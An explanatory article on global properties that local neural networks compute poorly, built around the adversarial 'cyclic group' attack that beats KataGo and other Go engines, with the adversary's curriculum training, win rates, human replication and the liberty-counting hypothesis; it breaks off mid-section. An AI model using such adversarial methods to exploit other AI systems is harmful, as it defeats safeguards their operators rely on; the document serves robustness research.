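# Global properties that local pattern-recognizing networks compute poorly

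## What makes a property global, and why is locality a problem?

A global property of an input depends on the whole input and can't be determined by simply weighing evidence from small pieces of it. Examples include whether a drawn figure is in one piece and whether the number of black squares on a grid is odd. Neural networks, the trained pattern recognizers behind most current AI, often get such properties wrong even when they do very well at the larger task. In a well-known case from the board game Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*) beat a program far stronger than any human by luring it into losing large groups of stones that loop back on themselves. The underlying question dates back to work in the 1960s on the perceptron, an early and very simple neural network.

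### Small pieces and whole figures

A grid has five rows and five columns. Its first, third and fifth rows are black. The second row is white except for its last square, and the fourth row is white except for its first. The 17 black squares form a single strip that runs right along the top row, left along the middle row and right along the bottom row.

You can find out whether the grid contains a black square by checking its 25 squares one at a time, in any order, and stopping at the first black one. The squares' relative positions don't matter.

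Parity is whether the number of black squares is odd or even. Seventeen black squares is an odd number, but changing the colour of any single square makes the count even. If the colours are random, a person who has checked 24 of the 25 squares can predict the parity no better than one who has checked none, because the answer still depends on the last square.

A figure is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside it. On this grid, a path steps between squares that share an edge. The snake is connected, but turning the one black square in the second row white would cut off the top row. A small window over the break would show only a white square between two black rows, and the intact snake already has eight places like that. Such a gap disconnects the snake only if no other square in the same row links the rows above and below. Small windows can still give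 some evidence about connectedness, since a black square surrounded by white proves that a figure with other squares is in pieces. Partial evidence is therefore more useful here than it is for parity.

Some properties that seem global can be tested locally. For example, a figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, pointed out that every failure of convexity shows up in three points: two inside the figure and one outside it on the line between them. So one can test every triple independently and accept the figure if none fails. They provisionally defined a "local" computation as many tests of this kind, each depending on a few points, with a very simple rule for combining the results. They then loosened the rule from unanimity to a weighted vote, which multiplies each test result by a fixed weight and accepts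 the figure if the sum passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had already proved that no fixed number of points per test is enough for connectedness, and that parity needs at least one test that covers every point.

A test can be "small" because it depends on few points, which can lie anywhere, or because it depends only on points that lie close together. The convexity test uses only three points at a time, but they can stretch across the figure. Minsky and Papert found the limit on number more interesting mathematically. The limit on distance matters more for the networks that play Go, because their layers impose it directly. Minsky and Papert also admitted that they could not make the contrast between local and global perfectly precise, since every attempt involved phrases like "easy to compute". Whether a property counts as local or global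 always depends on which pieces one allows and how one may combine them.

### How far a convolutional network reaches

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers using weights learned during training. In a convolutional network, each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. With 3×3 filters, the new value at a point is a weighted sum of the old values at that point and the eight around it, followed by a nonlinear step such as setting negative results to zero. The weights are the same at every point on a Go board, so a network that learns to detect a pattern in one corner can detect it in the others too. A layer usually computes many grids of values in parallel, called channels. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, padded the edges with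 extra values so that every layer's output kept the board's 19×19 shape.

The part of the input that can affect a given unit is its receptive field. After one layer of 3×3 filters it is a 3×3 square. In the next layer each unit draws on neighbours that each drew on their own neighbours, so the square grows to 5×5. Every further layer adds one point on each side:

$$\text{reach after } n \text{ layers} = n \text{ points}, \qquad \text{receptive field} = (2n+1)\times(2n+1)$$

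Twenty layers therefore carry information at most 20 points in any direction, over a square of 41×41. No choice of weights changes this.

A reach of 20 points spans a Go board, since opposite edges are 18 steps apart, but information from the far edge arrives at layer 18, which leaves only two layers to process it. The distance that matters for connectedness can also be the distance along the figure. In the small snake above, the two ends are four columns and four rows apart, but the path between them takes 16 steps. The same snake drawn over a full 19×19 board has 199 squares and a path of 198 steps. A network that tracked connectedness by passing a signal from each square to the next, one step per layer, would run out of layers long before the end. It might instead use a method that merges longer stretches, but training has to find that method.

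Most strong Go networks of the past decade are residual networks, which group their layers into blocks and add each block's input back onto its output. Each block then only has to compute a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. This shortcut adds each point's values back at the same point, so it does not extend the network's reach across the board. KataGo, the open-source program that Wang and colleagues attacked, began as a residual network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a final version with an initial 5×5 layer followed by 20 blocks of two 3×3 layers each, which gives a reach of 42 points, more than twice the width of the board.

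Wu added global pooling to get around the distance limit. At a few places in the network, it takes the mean and the maximum of a channel over the entire board and feeds the results back to every point. In a shorter training run without most of this pooling, KataGo finished with an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1153 instead of 1329. Wu estimates that it needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. Pooling makes some global properties easy to compute. The maximum shows whether there is a black square anywhere, and the mean is equivalent to a count, from which later layers could in principle work out parity. But both discard the positions of the squares. The snake has the same mean and maximum as 17 scattered squares, so pooling the raw colours doesn't help with connectedness.

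### Attention removes the limit on distance

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no neighbourhood restriction. The version for images, called a vision transformer, cuts a picture into patches and treats each one as an item in a list. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, treats each point of the board as an item. For each item, a self-attention layer scores how relevant every other item is, then takes an average of the others' contents weighted by those scores. Information from the bottom right corner can therefore reach the top left corner in a single layer. KataGo now also has transformer networks, which make fewer misreads in complicated fights, according to *Transformers are here*, a post from the Go analysis service AI Sensei.

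Attention does not remove the limit on successive steps. A network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only build on results from earlier ones. Suppose each square of the big snake starts with only the information of which neighbours it touches. One layer of attention gives the corner square access to all of this information at once, but as a weighted average of separate facts. The network still has to chain those facts together to work out that this square touches that one, which touches the next, and so on. If every layer could double the length of the linked stretch, eight doublings would cover the 198 steps. That is far better than 198 layers, but the number needed still grows with the length of the path, so a long enough path would need more layers than the network has.

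### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossings of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines of the board form a group; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two adjacent stones share six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the entire group comes off the board, however large it is. At the end, the player who occupies or surrounds more of the board wins.

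An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye, of a single point, the opponent can fill all the outside liberties and then play into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. This fails against two separate eyes, because a stone played into either one has no liberties, while the other eye still gives the group a liberty. A group that can stay on the board permanently is alive. A group that its owner cannot save is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

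Whether the group lives therefore depends on whether its stones are connected. If a break separates them into two groups with one eye each, the opponent can capture one group and then the other. A single stone far from both eyes can determine whether the stones are connected.

Go programmers have long given networks part of this information as input. Clark and Storkey tried marking each stone according to whether it had one, two, or three or more liberties. In KataGo, Wu marked stones with exactly one, two or three. Conventional code can follow a group from stone to stone and count its liberties exactly, so the network doesn't have to compute this global property for a group in immediate danger. KataGo's network gets no such mark for a group with four or more liberties and has to estimate the group's prospects without one.

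### How a Go engine chooses a move

Go's game tree is too large to search exhaustively. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates that a game has around 150 moves with around 250 choices each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, instead combined learned pattern recognition with a limited search. Its policy assigned a probability to each possible move, and its value function estimated the chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million moves by strong human players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

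KataGo follows AlphaZero. One network produces both a policy and a value, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses them to look ahead. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree of possible continuations, at each step choosing the move $c$ with the highest

$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, $P(c)$ is the policy's probability for it, $n(c)$ is how often the search has already tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries over all the alternatives, and $k$ is a constant (1.1 in KataGo). The search favours moves that have led to good positions, and moves that have a high policy probability but have rarely been tried. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages.

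An engine's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in this way before it moves. More visits generally mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits. But the search gets its evaluations from the same network, so it can correct a misjudged group only if it reaches positions where the mistake has become apparent.

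The engine trains by self-play. It plays both sides of a game, and the network then learns to match its policy to the moves the search favored and its value to the eventual winner. The improved network plays the next batch of games. KataGo's main run, as Wu describes it, took 19 days and produced 4.2 million games. Because every position comes from the engine's own play, a formation that strong play rarely produces will also be rare in the training data.

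### Three meanings of "computes poorly"

A network that gets a global property wrong may be unable to represent it, meaning that no setting of its weights would give the right answer on every input. Only a mathematical argument can show this, because a network that fails in an experiment may just have been badly trained. Minsky and Papert stressed that their proof about connectedness and short-range tests had nothing to do with learning. It relates the geometry of the figures to the algebra of weighted votes. Such a proof is conclusive, but only for the architecture it describes.

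Training may also fail to find suitable weights that exist. Showing this requires a construction that solves the problem, often with weights set by hand, and training runs that fail to find a solution despite enough relevant examples. Even then, the finding is limited to the training methods people tried. Minsky and Papert noted that the original perceptron's learning rule was known to find working weights whenever there were any. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee.

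The network may instead have learned a shortcut, a rule that agrees with the correct one on almost everything in its training data but fails on rare inputs. In Go, "a big group with many friendly stones nearby is safe" might be such a rule. High average accuracy is no evidence against a shortcut. Someone has to search for inputs where the two rules disagree, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. They frame their result as a gap between average-case and worst-case performance. By contrast, parity on random grids has no shortcut, because any rule that ignores even one square is right exactly half the time.

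The three explanations are easy to confuse, but they call for different fixes (a different architecture, a different training method, different data). Distance alone cannot fully explain why Go programs fall to the looping-group attack. The first programs it beat all used convolutional networks, which made the limited reach of convolution a plausible cause, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website on the attack, reports that an engine built on a vision transformer was still vulnerable. That engine had also learned in the AlphaZero style, from its own games.

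## What is the cyclic-group blind spot in Go engines?

A cyclic group is a Go group that forms a ring around a large area, usually with enemy stones inside. KataGo and other strong engines often evaluate such a group as safe even when the opponent can capture it, and losing it usually loses the game.

### A typical game

A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team annotated a game in which their adversary, playing White, beat KataGo, which played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White played poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have been well ahead.

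At move 20 White started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and left the centre to Black, played by KataGo. The team suspects that this helped White later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could leave many moves there unanswered. At move 74 White began to use the seemingly dead stones. Over about the next hundred moves, KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small group while White built a wall around the ring.

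To live, a ring trapped in this way has to make two eyes, break out, or win a race in which Black tries to capture the stones inside before White fills the ring's liberties. If Black wins the race, the ring gains a large space of its own and lives. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and the game went on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovery.

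In games like this, KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This happens only when the ring is complete or nearly so. David Wu, KataGo's creator, compared positions in which one side surrounds an enemy group. KataGo consistently misjudged them when the surrounding stones formed a closed loop, but not when he broke the loop and kept the inner group enclosed. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing the colour of one or two stones. The change didn't affect any group's status or the best next move, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, don't cause these errors. Wu's explanation is that the network counts a large ring's liberties several times.

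In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu calls the error a "consistent misevaluation" that makes cyclic groups of either colour look more alive than they are. KataGo may therefore also miss a chance to capture its opponent's ring.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

The adversary learned to build rings without being programmed to. Wang and colleagues started with random weights in a network much smaller than KataGo's (6 blocks of 96 channels, against 40 blocks of 256) and trained it in the AlphaZero style, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. Whenever the adversary's search reached a KataGo turn, it sampled a move from KataGo's policy, in effect assuming that KataGo does no search.

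An adversary that starts as a random network would lose almost every game to a superhuman engine, so the team used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network, then ten stronger ones, ending with the strongest available at the time of the main experiments, called Latest. These networks played without search. The team then gave Latest search and raised its visits in steps from 2 to 131,072. The adversary advanced when it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

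An earlier adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which eventually found the ring attack. At around 220 million training steps, the new adversary was winning when KataGo played without search, by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not cyclic. The ring attack became its main method from about 270 million steps, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million.

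The whole run took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, 14% of the team's estimate for Latest, which is itself a lower bound. A version of the adversary from about halfway through the run's computing already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attack used an even smaller share of the games, about 1 million against 56.6 million for KataGo, but the later games each took much more computing because KataGo was searching so heavily in them.

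The finished adversary used 600 visits per move. Its results against Latest, with the passing rule switched off, were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With the passing rule on, the adversary won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, so it wasn't relying on the earlier passing trick. Fifty games is a small sample, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. But KataGo still lost most of the games at ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

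The attack also needs a large enough board. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 upwards, but it built rings and won only on boards of at least 12×12.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The same adversary loses to beginners. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team also ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. It was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo, but the team doubts that a better model of human play would have helped much.

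KataGo beats top professionals, who would easily beat a novice, but a novice beats the adversary that beats KataGo. This would not happen if the adversary were simply better at Go. The adversary also doesn't win by looking further ahead, since its results against KataGo stopped improving once it had more than 600 visits.

### People can do it too

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. The project's page *Human games* lists the results. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was run by someone outside the team and was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned but had fallen too far behind elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat KataGo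 and Leela Zero, another open-source engine, when each had 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

JBXKata005 lost even when it started with nine handicap stones on the board. With that head start, a top human player would almost certainly beat any human or machine. For comparison, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a July 2026 match. Shin played solid, conventional Go, but received two stones and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

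Pelrine's method follows the adversary's. The player sets up an inner group, gets the engine to surround it, then surrounds the engine's ring and makes the capture certain before the engine defends. The player must also secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The execution does not have to be perfect. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's outer wall was full of defects at move 141, and the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

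Other people soon copied the method. A poster in the *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thread reported beating a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts, which are roughly equivalent to visits. The bot was much weaker than Pelrine's opponent, but it would still rank well inside the world's top 500 by Wang and colleagues' estimates.

### The same misjudgement in other engines

Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary on two engines it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both engines played at a strength the team expected to be superhuman.

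These rates look like evidence that the other engines are mostly immune. But a novice-level player should win essentially no games at all. On the Elo scale, a player who wins a fraction $p$ of games against an opponent is weaker by

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

points. For 5 wins in 142 games, $d$ is about 575. Wang and colleagues estimate ELF OpenGo at 4,395 or more at this setting, so a player who earned that result by ordinary skill would be rated about 3,820. The best human at the time stood at 3,845.

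The adversary can have a low win rate against an engine that makes the same misjudgement, because winning also depends on other things. The engine first has to build the ring, and engines differ in the moves they prefer. The adversary then has to close its outer wall, but against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo it was predicting KataGo's replies, which often differed from the real ones. The engine must not rescue the ring by accident. Finally, the adversary has to find the capture, and the capture has to be worth more than everything it gave up.

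When the adversary loses to KataGo, the same steps fail. Wang and colleagues examined ten of these losses, and in every one KataGo had built a ring or was one stone short of completing one. In four games, the adversary missed a winning capture that was available immediately or on its next turn. In the other six, KataGo broke through the outer wall or connected to another group, often with moves that a player with a big lead might also make to tidy up. One of the early, weak KataGo networks became harder to beat as the attack developed, apparently because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead and some of them happened to save the group.

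Setting up a position by hand and reading off the network's evaluation avoids all these complications. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls doing this with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo a couple of years before the attack and finding that both had great trouble with cyclic groups. He has since reported the same of MiniGo, so the problem has appeared in four independently trained networks, including KataGo's. Wu gives no error counts, but his findings are consistent with the wins by human players. Pelrine did far better against Leela Zero than the adversary had, and other players have used the ring attack successfully on ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. I therefore read the 6.1% and 3.5% as measures of how well one adversary's way of playing transfers to other engines.

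### How rare are large rings?

Go players surround things all the time, but the surrounding stones rarely form one unbroken loop around a large area. Wu estimates that large rings which aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to make the Go news. The 0.1% figure is an informed guess, but Wu adds that KataGo's judgements shifted noticeably after a few tenths of a percent of its training games began from such positions, which suggests that they had been much rarer before.

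If 0.1% of games contain a large ring, the 56.6 million games used to train Latest would include about 57,000 such games. But many of these would not have exposed the error of treating every large ring as safe, because a large ring often does live. An enclosed space normally fails as an eye if the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may still be connected around the other side, so two such spaces can be enough to live. Go players call this a two-headed dragon.

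This also helps explain why few people knew about the weakness. Wu knew that engines misjudged these positions, but Wang and colleagues learned this only after they had trained the adversary, and nobody knew that an opponent could create such positions in nearly every game.

### What more search repairs

KataGo loses less often when it searches more visits per move, but that alone doesn't show that it judges rings better. The adversary plans as if KataGo did no search, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. KataGo may also build fewer rings when it searches more.

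Wang and colleagues therefore tested judgement separately. From each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, their expert picked the last position in which it could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits to find a winning move. More search clearly helped on this fixed set of positions. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, in seven with 250,000 and in eight with 500,000.

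The adversary can respond by setting deeper traps. In the games it won, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when KataGo used relatively little search, and 8.4 moves after when KataGo used ten million visits. Each additional move multiplies the lines of play that KataGo must search to find the mistake. When the team gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

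A billion visits is roughly a hundred times what engines use in tournaments against each other, so more search alone is not a practical fix. Later KataGo networks, which have trained on ring positions, are harder to beat but still vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new ring-building adversary won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version with 65,536 visits.

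## Why would a network misjudge a group that loops back on itself?

The leading explanation comes from Wu, who thinks the network has learned to count a group's liberties or eyes by passing a running total along the stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the network keeps adding the same liberties to the total. Tests on edited positions strongly suggest that the loop itself causes the error, but no one has yet found the counting process inside a network.

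### A count that travels along the stones

Wu compares the point-by-point spread of information through 3×3 filters to a game of telephone. The layers don't share weights, so the network has to learn each step separately, and training favours small changes that immediately improve its predictions. Wu argues that training could easily settle on a simple relay, in which some channels carry liberty counts in each direction along connected stones.

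A stone sits in an east–west row, with an empty point to its north and an enemy stone to its south. A count of three arrives from the east, representing three liberties further along. The stone's own liberty raises the count to four, which continues west. Similarly, a count of one arriving from the west becomes two and continues east.

In symbols, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties that touch stone $i$. The message from stone $i$ to a neighbouring stone $j$ of the same group is

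$$m_{i\to j}^{(t+1)} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}^{(t)}$$

where $t$ is the number of layers so far, $k$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $i$, and all messages start at zero. Leaving out $j$ stops a count from bouncing straight back to where it came from. The estimate at stone $i$ for the whole group is $\ell_i$ plus all the messages that arrive there.

In a group without loops, there is exactly one path along the stones between any two of them. Each liberty therefore reaches each stone once, and the estimate is right as soon as enough layers have passed for counts to arrive from the far ends. (This assumes that each liberty touches only one stone. The empty point in the crook of an L-shaped group touches two, so a real network would need a correction for such cases.)

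Wu has also given a shorter version, which the forum user luigi quotes in a reply. It describes a procedure that starts anywhere on the group and follows it in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until the group ends. The procedure treats the group as safe if it counts two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, but on a large ring it never reaches an end.

### Twenty stones in a ring

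Twenty black stones, numbered clockwise from 1 to 20, form a ring along the border of a 6×6 square. Stones 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 each touch one liberty that no other stone in the ring touches, and enemy stones fill all the other neighbouring points, so the ring has five liberties. Cutting the ring between stones 20 and 1 and laying it out in a line gives a comparison group with the same five liberties.

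The table gives the estimate at stone 11 under the counting rule.

| Layers | Estimate in the line | Estimate in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 14 | 5 | 8 |
| 18 | 5 | 10 |
| 22 | 5 | 12 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 |
| 80 | 5 | 40 |

The liberties at stones 9 and 13 are counted at stone 11 at layer 2, and those at stones 5 and 17 at layer 6. The line and the ring give identical results up to layer 9. At layer 10, the count for the liberty at stone 1 arrives. It can come from only one side in the line, so the estimate stops at the correct total of five. In the ring it arrives from both sides at once, so the rule adds it twice and the estimate rises to six. The counts then keep travelling around the ring in both directions, adding another ten to the estimate with every full lap of 20 layers.

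The KataGo network that lost to the adversary has 80 layers (40 blocks of two), enough for a count to go around the ring four times. A real network is unlikely to follow the rule so literally for so long, but counting each liberty twice can be enough to lose a race. Suppose Black's ring has five liberties and is racing a neighbouring White group with eight. White needs five moves to capture the ring and Black needs eight to capture the White group, so Black loses the race unless something changes. But if the network estimates that the ring has ten liberties, Black seems comfortably ahead and has no reason to defend.

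Counting eyes goes wrong with even less repetition. If the ring has one eye, which enters the count at stone 1, the estimate at stone 11 is already two eyes at layer 10. Counting the eye twice therefore makes a group that the opponent can kill seem permanently safe.

### The unrolled graph

This failure affects any message-passing method, regardless of the particular sum, if the points have no labels that tell them apart. In such a method, each point repeatedly sends summaries to its neighbours.

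After $t$ layers, the values at a stone can depend only on what lies along walks of up to $t$ steps from it. The "unrolled" graph shows all these walks without marking when two of them reach the same stone. If the walks never double back, a branching group unrolls into itself, while a ring unrolls into an endless line that repeats the same 20 stones.

A ring of 40 stones with a liberty at every fourth stone has ten liberties, and a ring of 20 with the same spacing has five, but both unroll into the same endless line. Any method that works only from the unrolled graph must give the same estimate at corresponding stones of the two rings, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, however good its arithmetic.

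The network could still detect that something is unusual, but this would not give it the correct count. On a line, a signal marking the end of the group eventually arrives from both sides. On a ring, that signal never arrives, and after enough layers its absence could serve as a warning.

Graph neural networks, which learn to pass messages over any set of linked points, have the same limit in their simple form. A standard example compares a ring of six points with two separate triangles. Both graphs have six points, each with two neighbours. If all the points start with the same value, each receives two copies of that value at the first layer, so their values remain equal to one another there and at every later layer. The totals for the two graphs are also equal, so no choice of weights or number of layers can separate them. Since the ring is connected and the pair of triangles is not, these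 networks cannot decide connectedness either. Go boards have no triangles, but one ring of 24 identical stones and two rings of 12 pose the same problem.

A similar effect occurs in belief propagation, a method for working out the probabilities of linked uncertain facts. Each fact sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence that has reached it from elsewhere. The result is exact when the links form a tree, but on a loop a piece of evidence can travel round and come back as if it were new. Evidence that should raise even odds to 2:1 would raise them to 8:1 if it counted three times at full strength. In practice the links are often weak enough that the repeated evidence fades, so belief propagation can still give useful answers on loops. The liberty count has no such fading, so every repetition raises the total.

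### Why a Go network could still get it right

A convolutional network can tell the points of a Go board apart. A 3×3 filter has a separate weight for each of its nine positions, so it can treat a neighbour to the east differently from one to the north. Wu also describes a channel in KataGo's input that marks which points are on the board. This makes points at the edge look different from points in the middle, and each further layer can carry that difference one point inward. Eighteen layers are enough to give every point its distance from all four edges, which uniquely identifies its position.

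A message-passing method can handle the ring of 20 if each point on the board has a numbered address. At each layer, every stone passes on the highest number that has reached it so far. After ten layers all 20 stones hold the same number, which belongs to one particular stone. The count can then start and stop at that stone, as if the ring were cut there. Counting takes about 19 more layers, which keeps the total well within the depth of a 40-block network, though a much longer ring would still exceed it.

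KataGo's global pooling offers another way to count liberties. An average over the board includes each marked point once, whatever the group's shape, so a network that had marked one group's liberties could count them without following the stones.

The unrolled graph therefore shows why one natural method fails, but it doesn't show that Go networks can't represent a better one, and Wu doesn't claim that they can't. In his account, a better method would need messages to carry extra information about where each liberty came from, or about which parts of the ring a count had already passed through. That would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Large rings that aren't safe for other reasons are so rare in self-play that learning the method would bring little benefit during training.

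An explanation based on rarity also has to account for why small rings cause no trouble. Under the plain counting rule they should be the worst case, because a count would travel around the eight stones surrounding a single point ten times in 80 layers. Wu points out that a network can recognise such a small shape directly within a few layers, that the shape appears constantly in the training data, and that the network has to recognise it anyway to count eyes. The opposite corners of a ring of 20 stones are also only five points apart in each direction, so five layers are enough for every stone to receive information from all the others. But a large ring can take a huge number of shapes, so the network would have to learn a general method instead of one pattern.

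Wu's hypothesis combines two of the three explanations for a network's failure: training finds an easy method first, and the training data contain few examples where that method fails.

### What happens when the ring breaks

The best evidence is that KataGo's error disappeared when Wu edited the positions to break the ring. He used a crosscut, a 2×2 square with two black stones on one diagonal and two white stones on the other. Neither pair is connected along the lines of the board, so the black stones no longer form a closed loop, but the white stones inside still have no connection to the outside. The result was the same whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or were shared with the group inside it.

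Wu described these edits in reply to an objection on the forum LessWrong that his theory "can't be the whole story", because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu answered that this supports the theory, since if KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large loop but fails when there is one, the loop must be causing the failure.

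That answers the part of the objection about the loop, but it doesn't show that the network is counting anything. The network might instead have learned that a solid closed wall around a large area usually lives. This shortcut would also fail on closed rings and work again after a crosscut.

KataGo overrates rings of either colour, which fits both ideas, but they differ on how the error should depend on a ring's eyes and liberties. If the network counts the same eye several times, it can mistake one eye for two, but it should still find none in a ring that has none. Repeated counting should also make a ring with very few liberties look weaker than one with many. Under the shortcut, the exact numbers should matter much less. According to Wang and colleagues, Wu built sets of ring positions with different numbers of liberties and "false" eyes, but he made them to train KataGo and has not published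 a breakdown of its errors on them.

In some games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo already misjudged a ring that was still missing one stone. A count that followed only directly connected stones would have stopped at the gap. But Go players treat two stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, and doing the same would help a network. If the network's count crosses such gaps, it would treat an almost complete ring like a complete one. The count would still stop at a crosscut, because the opponent has already separated the stones there.

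### Errors on groups without loops

Networks had trouble counting liberties long before anyone used looped groups against them. Leela Zero doesn't get liberty counts as input, and its users collected positions in which it failed to notice that a large group had only one liberty left, or would have only one after a certain move. Wu wrote at the time that the problem affected large groups, often with many spines like a sea urchin, but not small ones. When he gave networks the liberty counts as input, the blind spots for groups short of liberties disappeared, as far as he could tell.

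KataGo's input marks groups that have one, two or three liberties, but an early form of the adversary still beat KataGo, playing without search, by exploiting a shortage of liberties. Wang and colleagues found that these games often ended when KataGo filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and so lost both. The marks may not help much here because they describe the board before the move, while the danger depends on how many liberties the connected group has after it.

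Most of the groups captured in this way were not rings. These errors make it more plausible that Go networks count large groups badly, but they are also evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which the network's method is exact on every branching group. In his comments on Leela Zero, Wu describes a messier process, in which networks learn many rules of thumb that work almost all the time but fail in rare cases. A relay of counts could be one of these rules, with large rings as its most serious failure.

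### Why eyes may be easier to study than liberties

Wu recommends that researchers looking for the mechanism start with eyes. His experiments suggest that networks misjudge eyes on rings in exactly the same way as they misjudge liberties, and eyes should leave a clearer trace.

One reason is that a strong player, and presumably a strong network, rarely needs the literal number of liberties. The more useful number is how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Suppose a group has two liberties, but the opponent can't safely fill one of them without first playing a connecting move elsewhere. Capturing the group takes three moves, so it effectively has three liberties. This number can also depend on which enemy group it is fighting. The network might therefore never compute the literal liberty count that a researcher looks for inside it. For eyes, the network only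 has to distinguish between none, one, and two or more.

The effect of a wrong eye count is also easier to predict than the effect of a wrong liberty count. In the training data, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them, so a network that mistakenly counts two eyes in a ring should confidently treat the ring as alive. But a group with 20 liberties and no eyes can still die if all the groups around it are permanently safe, and different networks may respond differently to unusually high liberty counts.

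The timing of KataGo's mistakes also suggests that it may miscount a ring's eyes. As the opponent fills the ring's liberties, the input marks should show the true number once only three are left. Yet KataGo's confidence often drops suddenly just one move before the capture, when the ring has a single liberty. A mistaken eye count would explain the delay, because a group whose only liberties are two one-point eyes has exactly two liberties and is safe. A mark for two liberties is therefore consistent with the ring having two eyes, but a mark for one liberty rules that out. This evidence is only suggestive, because a network that was slow to recognise the danger could produce the same late drop.

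### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error in KataGo's activations, the values its layers compute for a position. They compared boards with a ring to nearly identical boards on which the ring was broken or incomplete. They built one pair by hand, took another from a game between a team member and KataGo, and adapted a third from one of the adversary's games. The ring was dead in the first two pairs and alive in the third. In a fourth pair, used as a control, the ring was broken on both boards, and the one stone that differed did not affect the ring.

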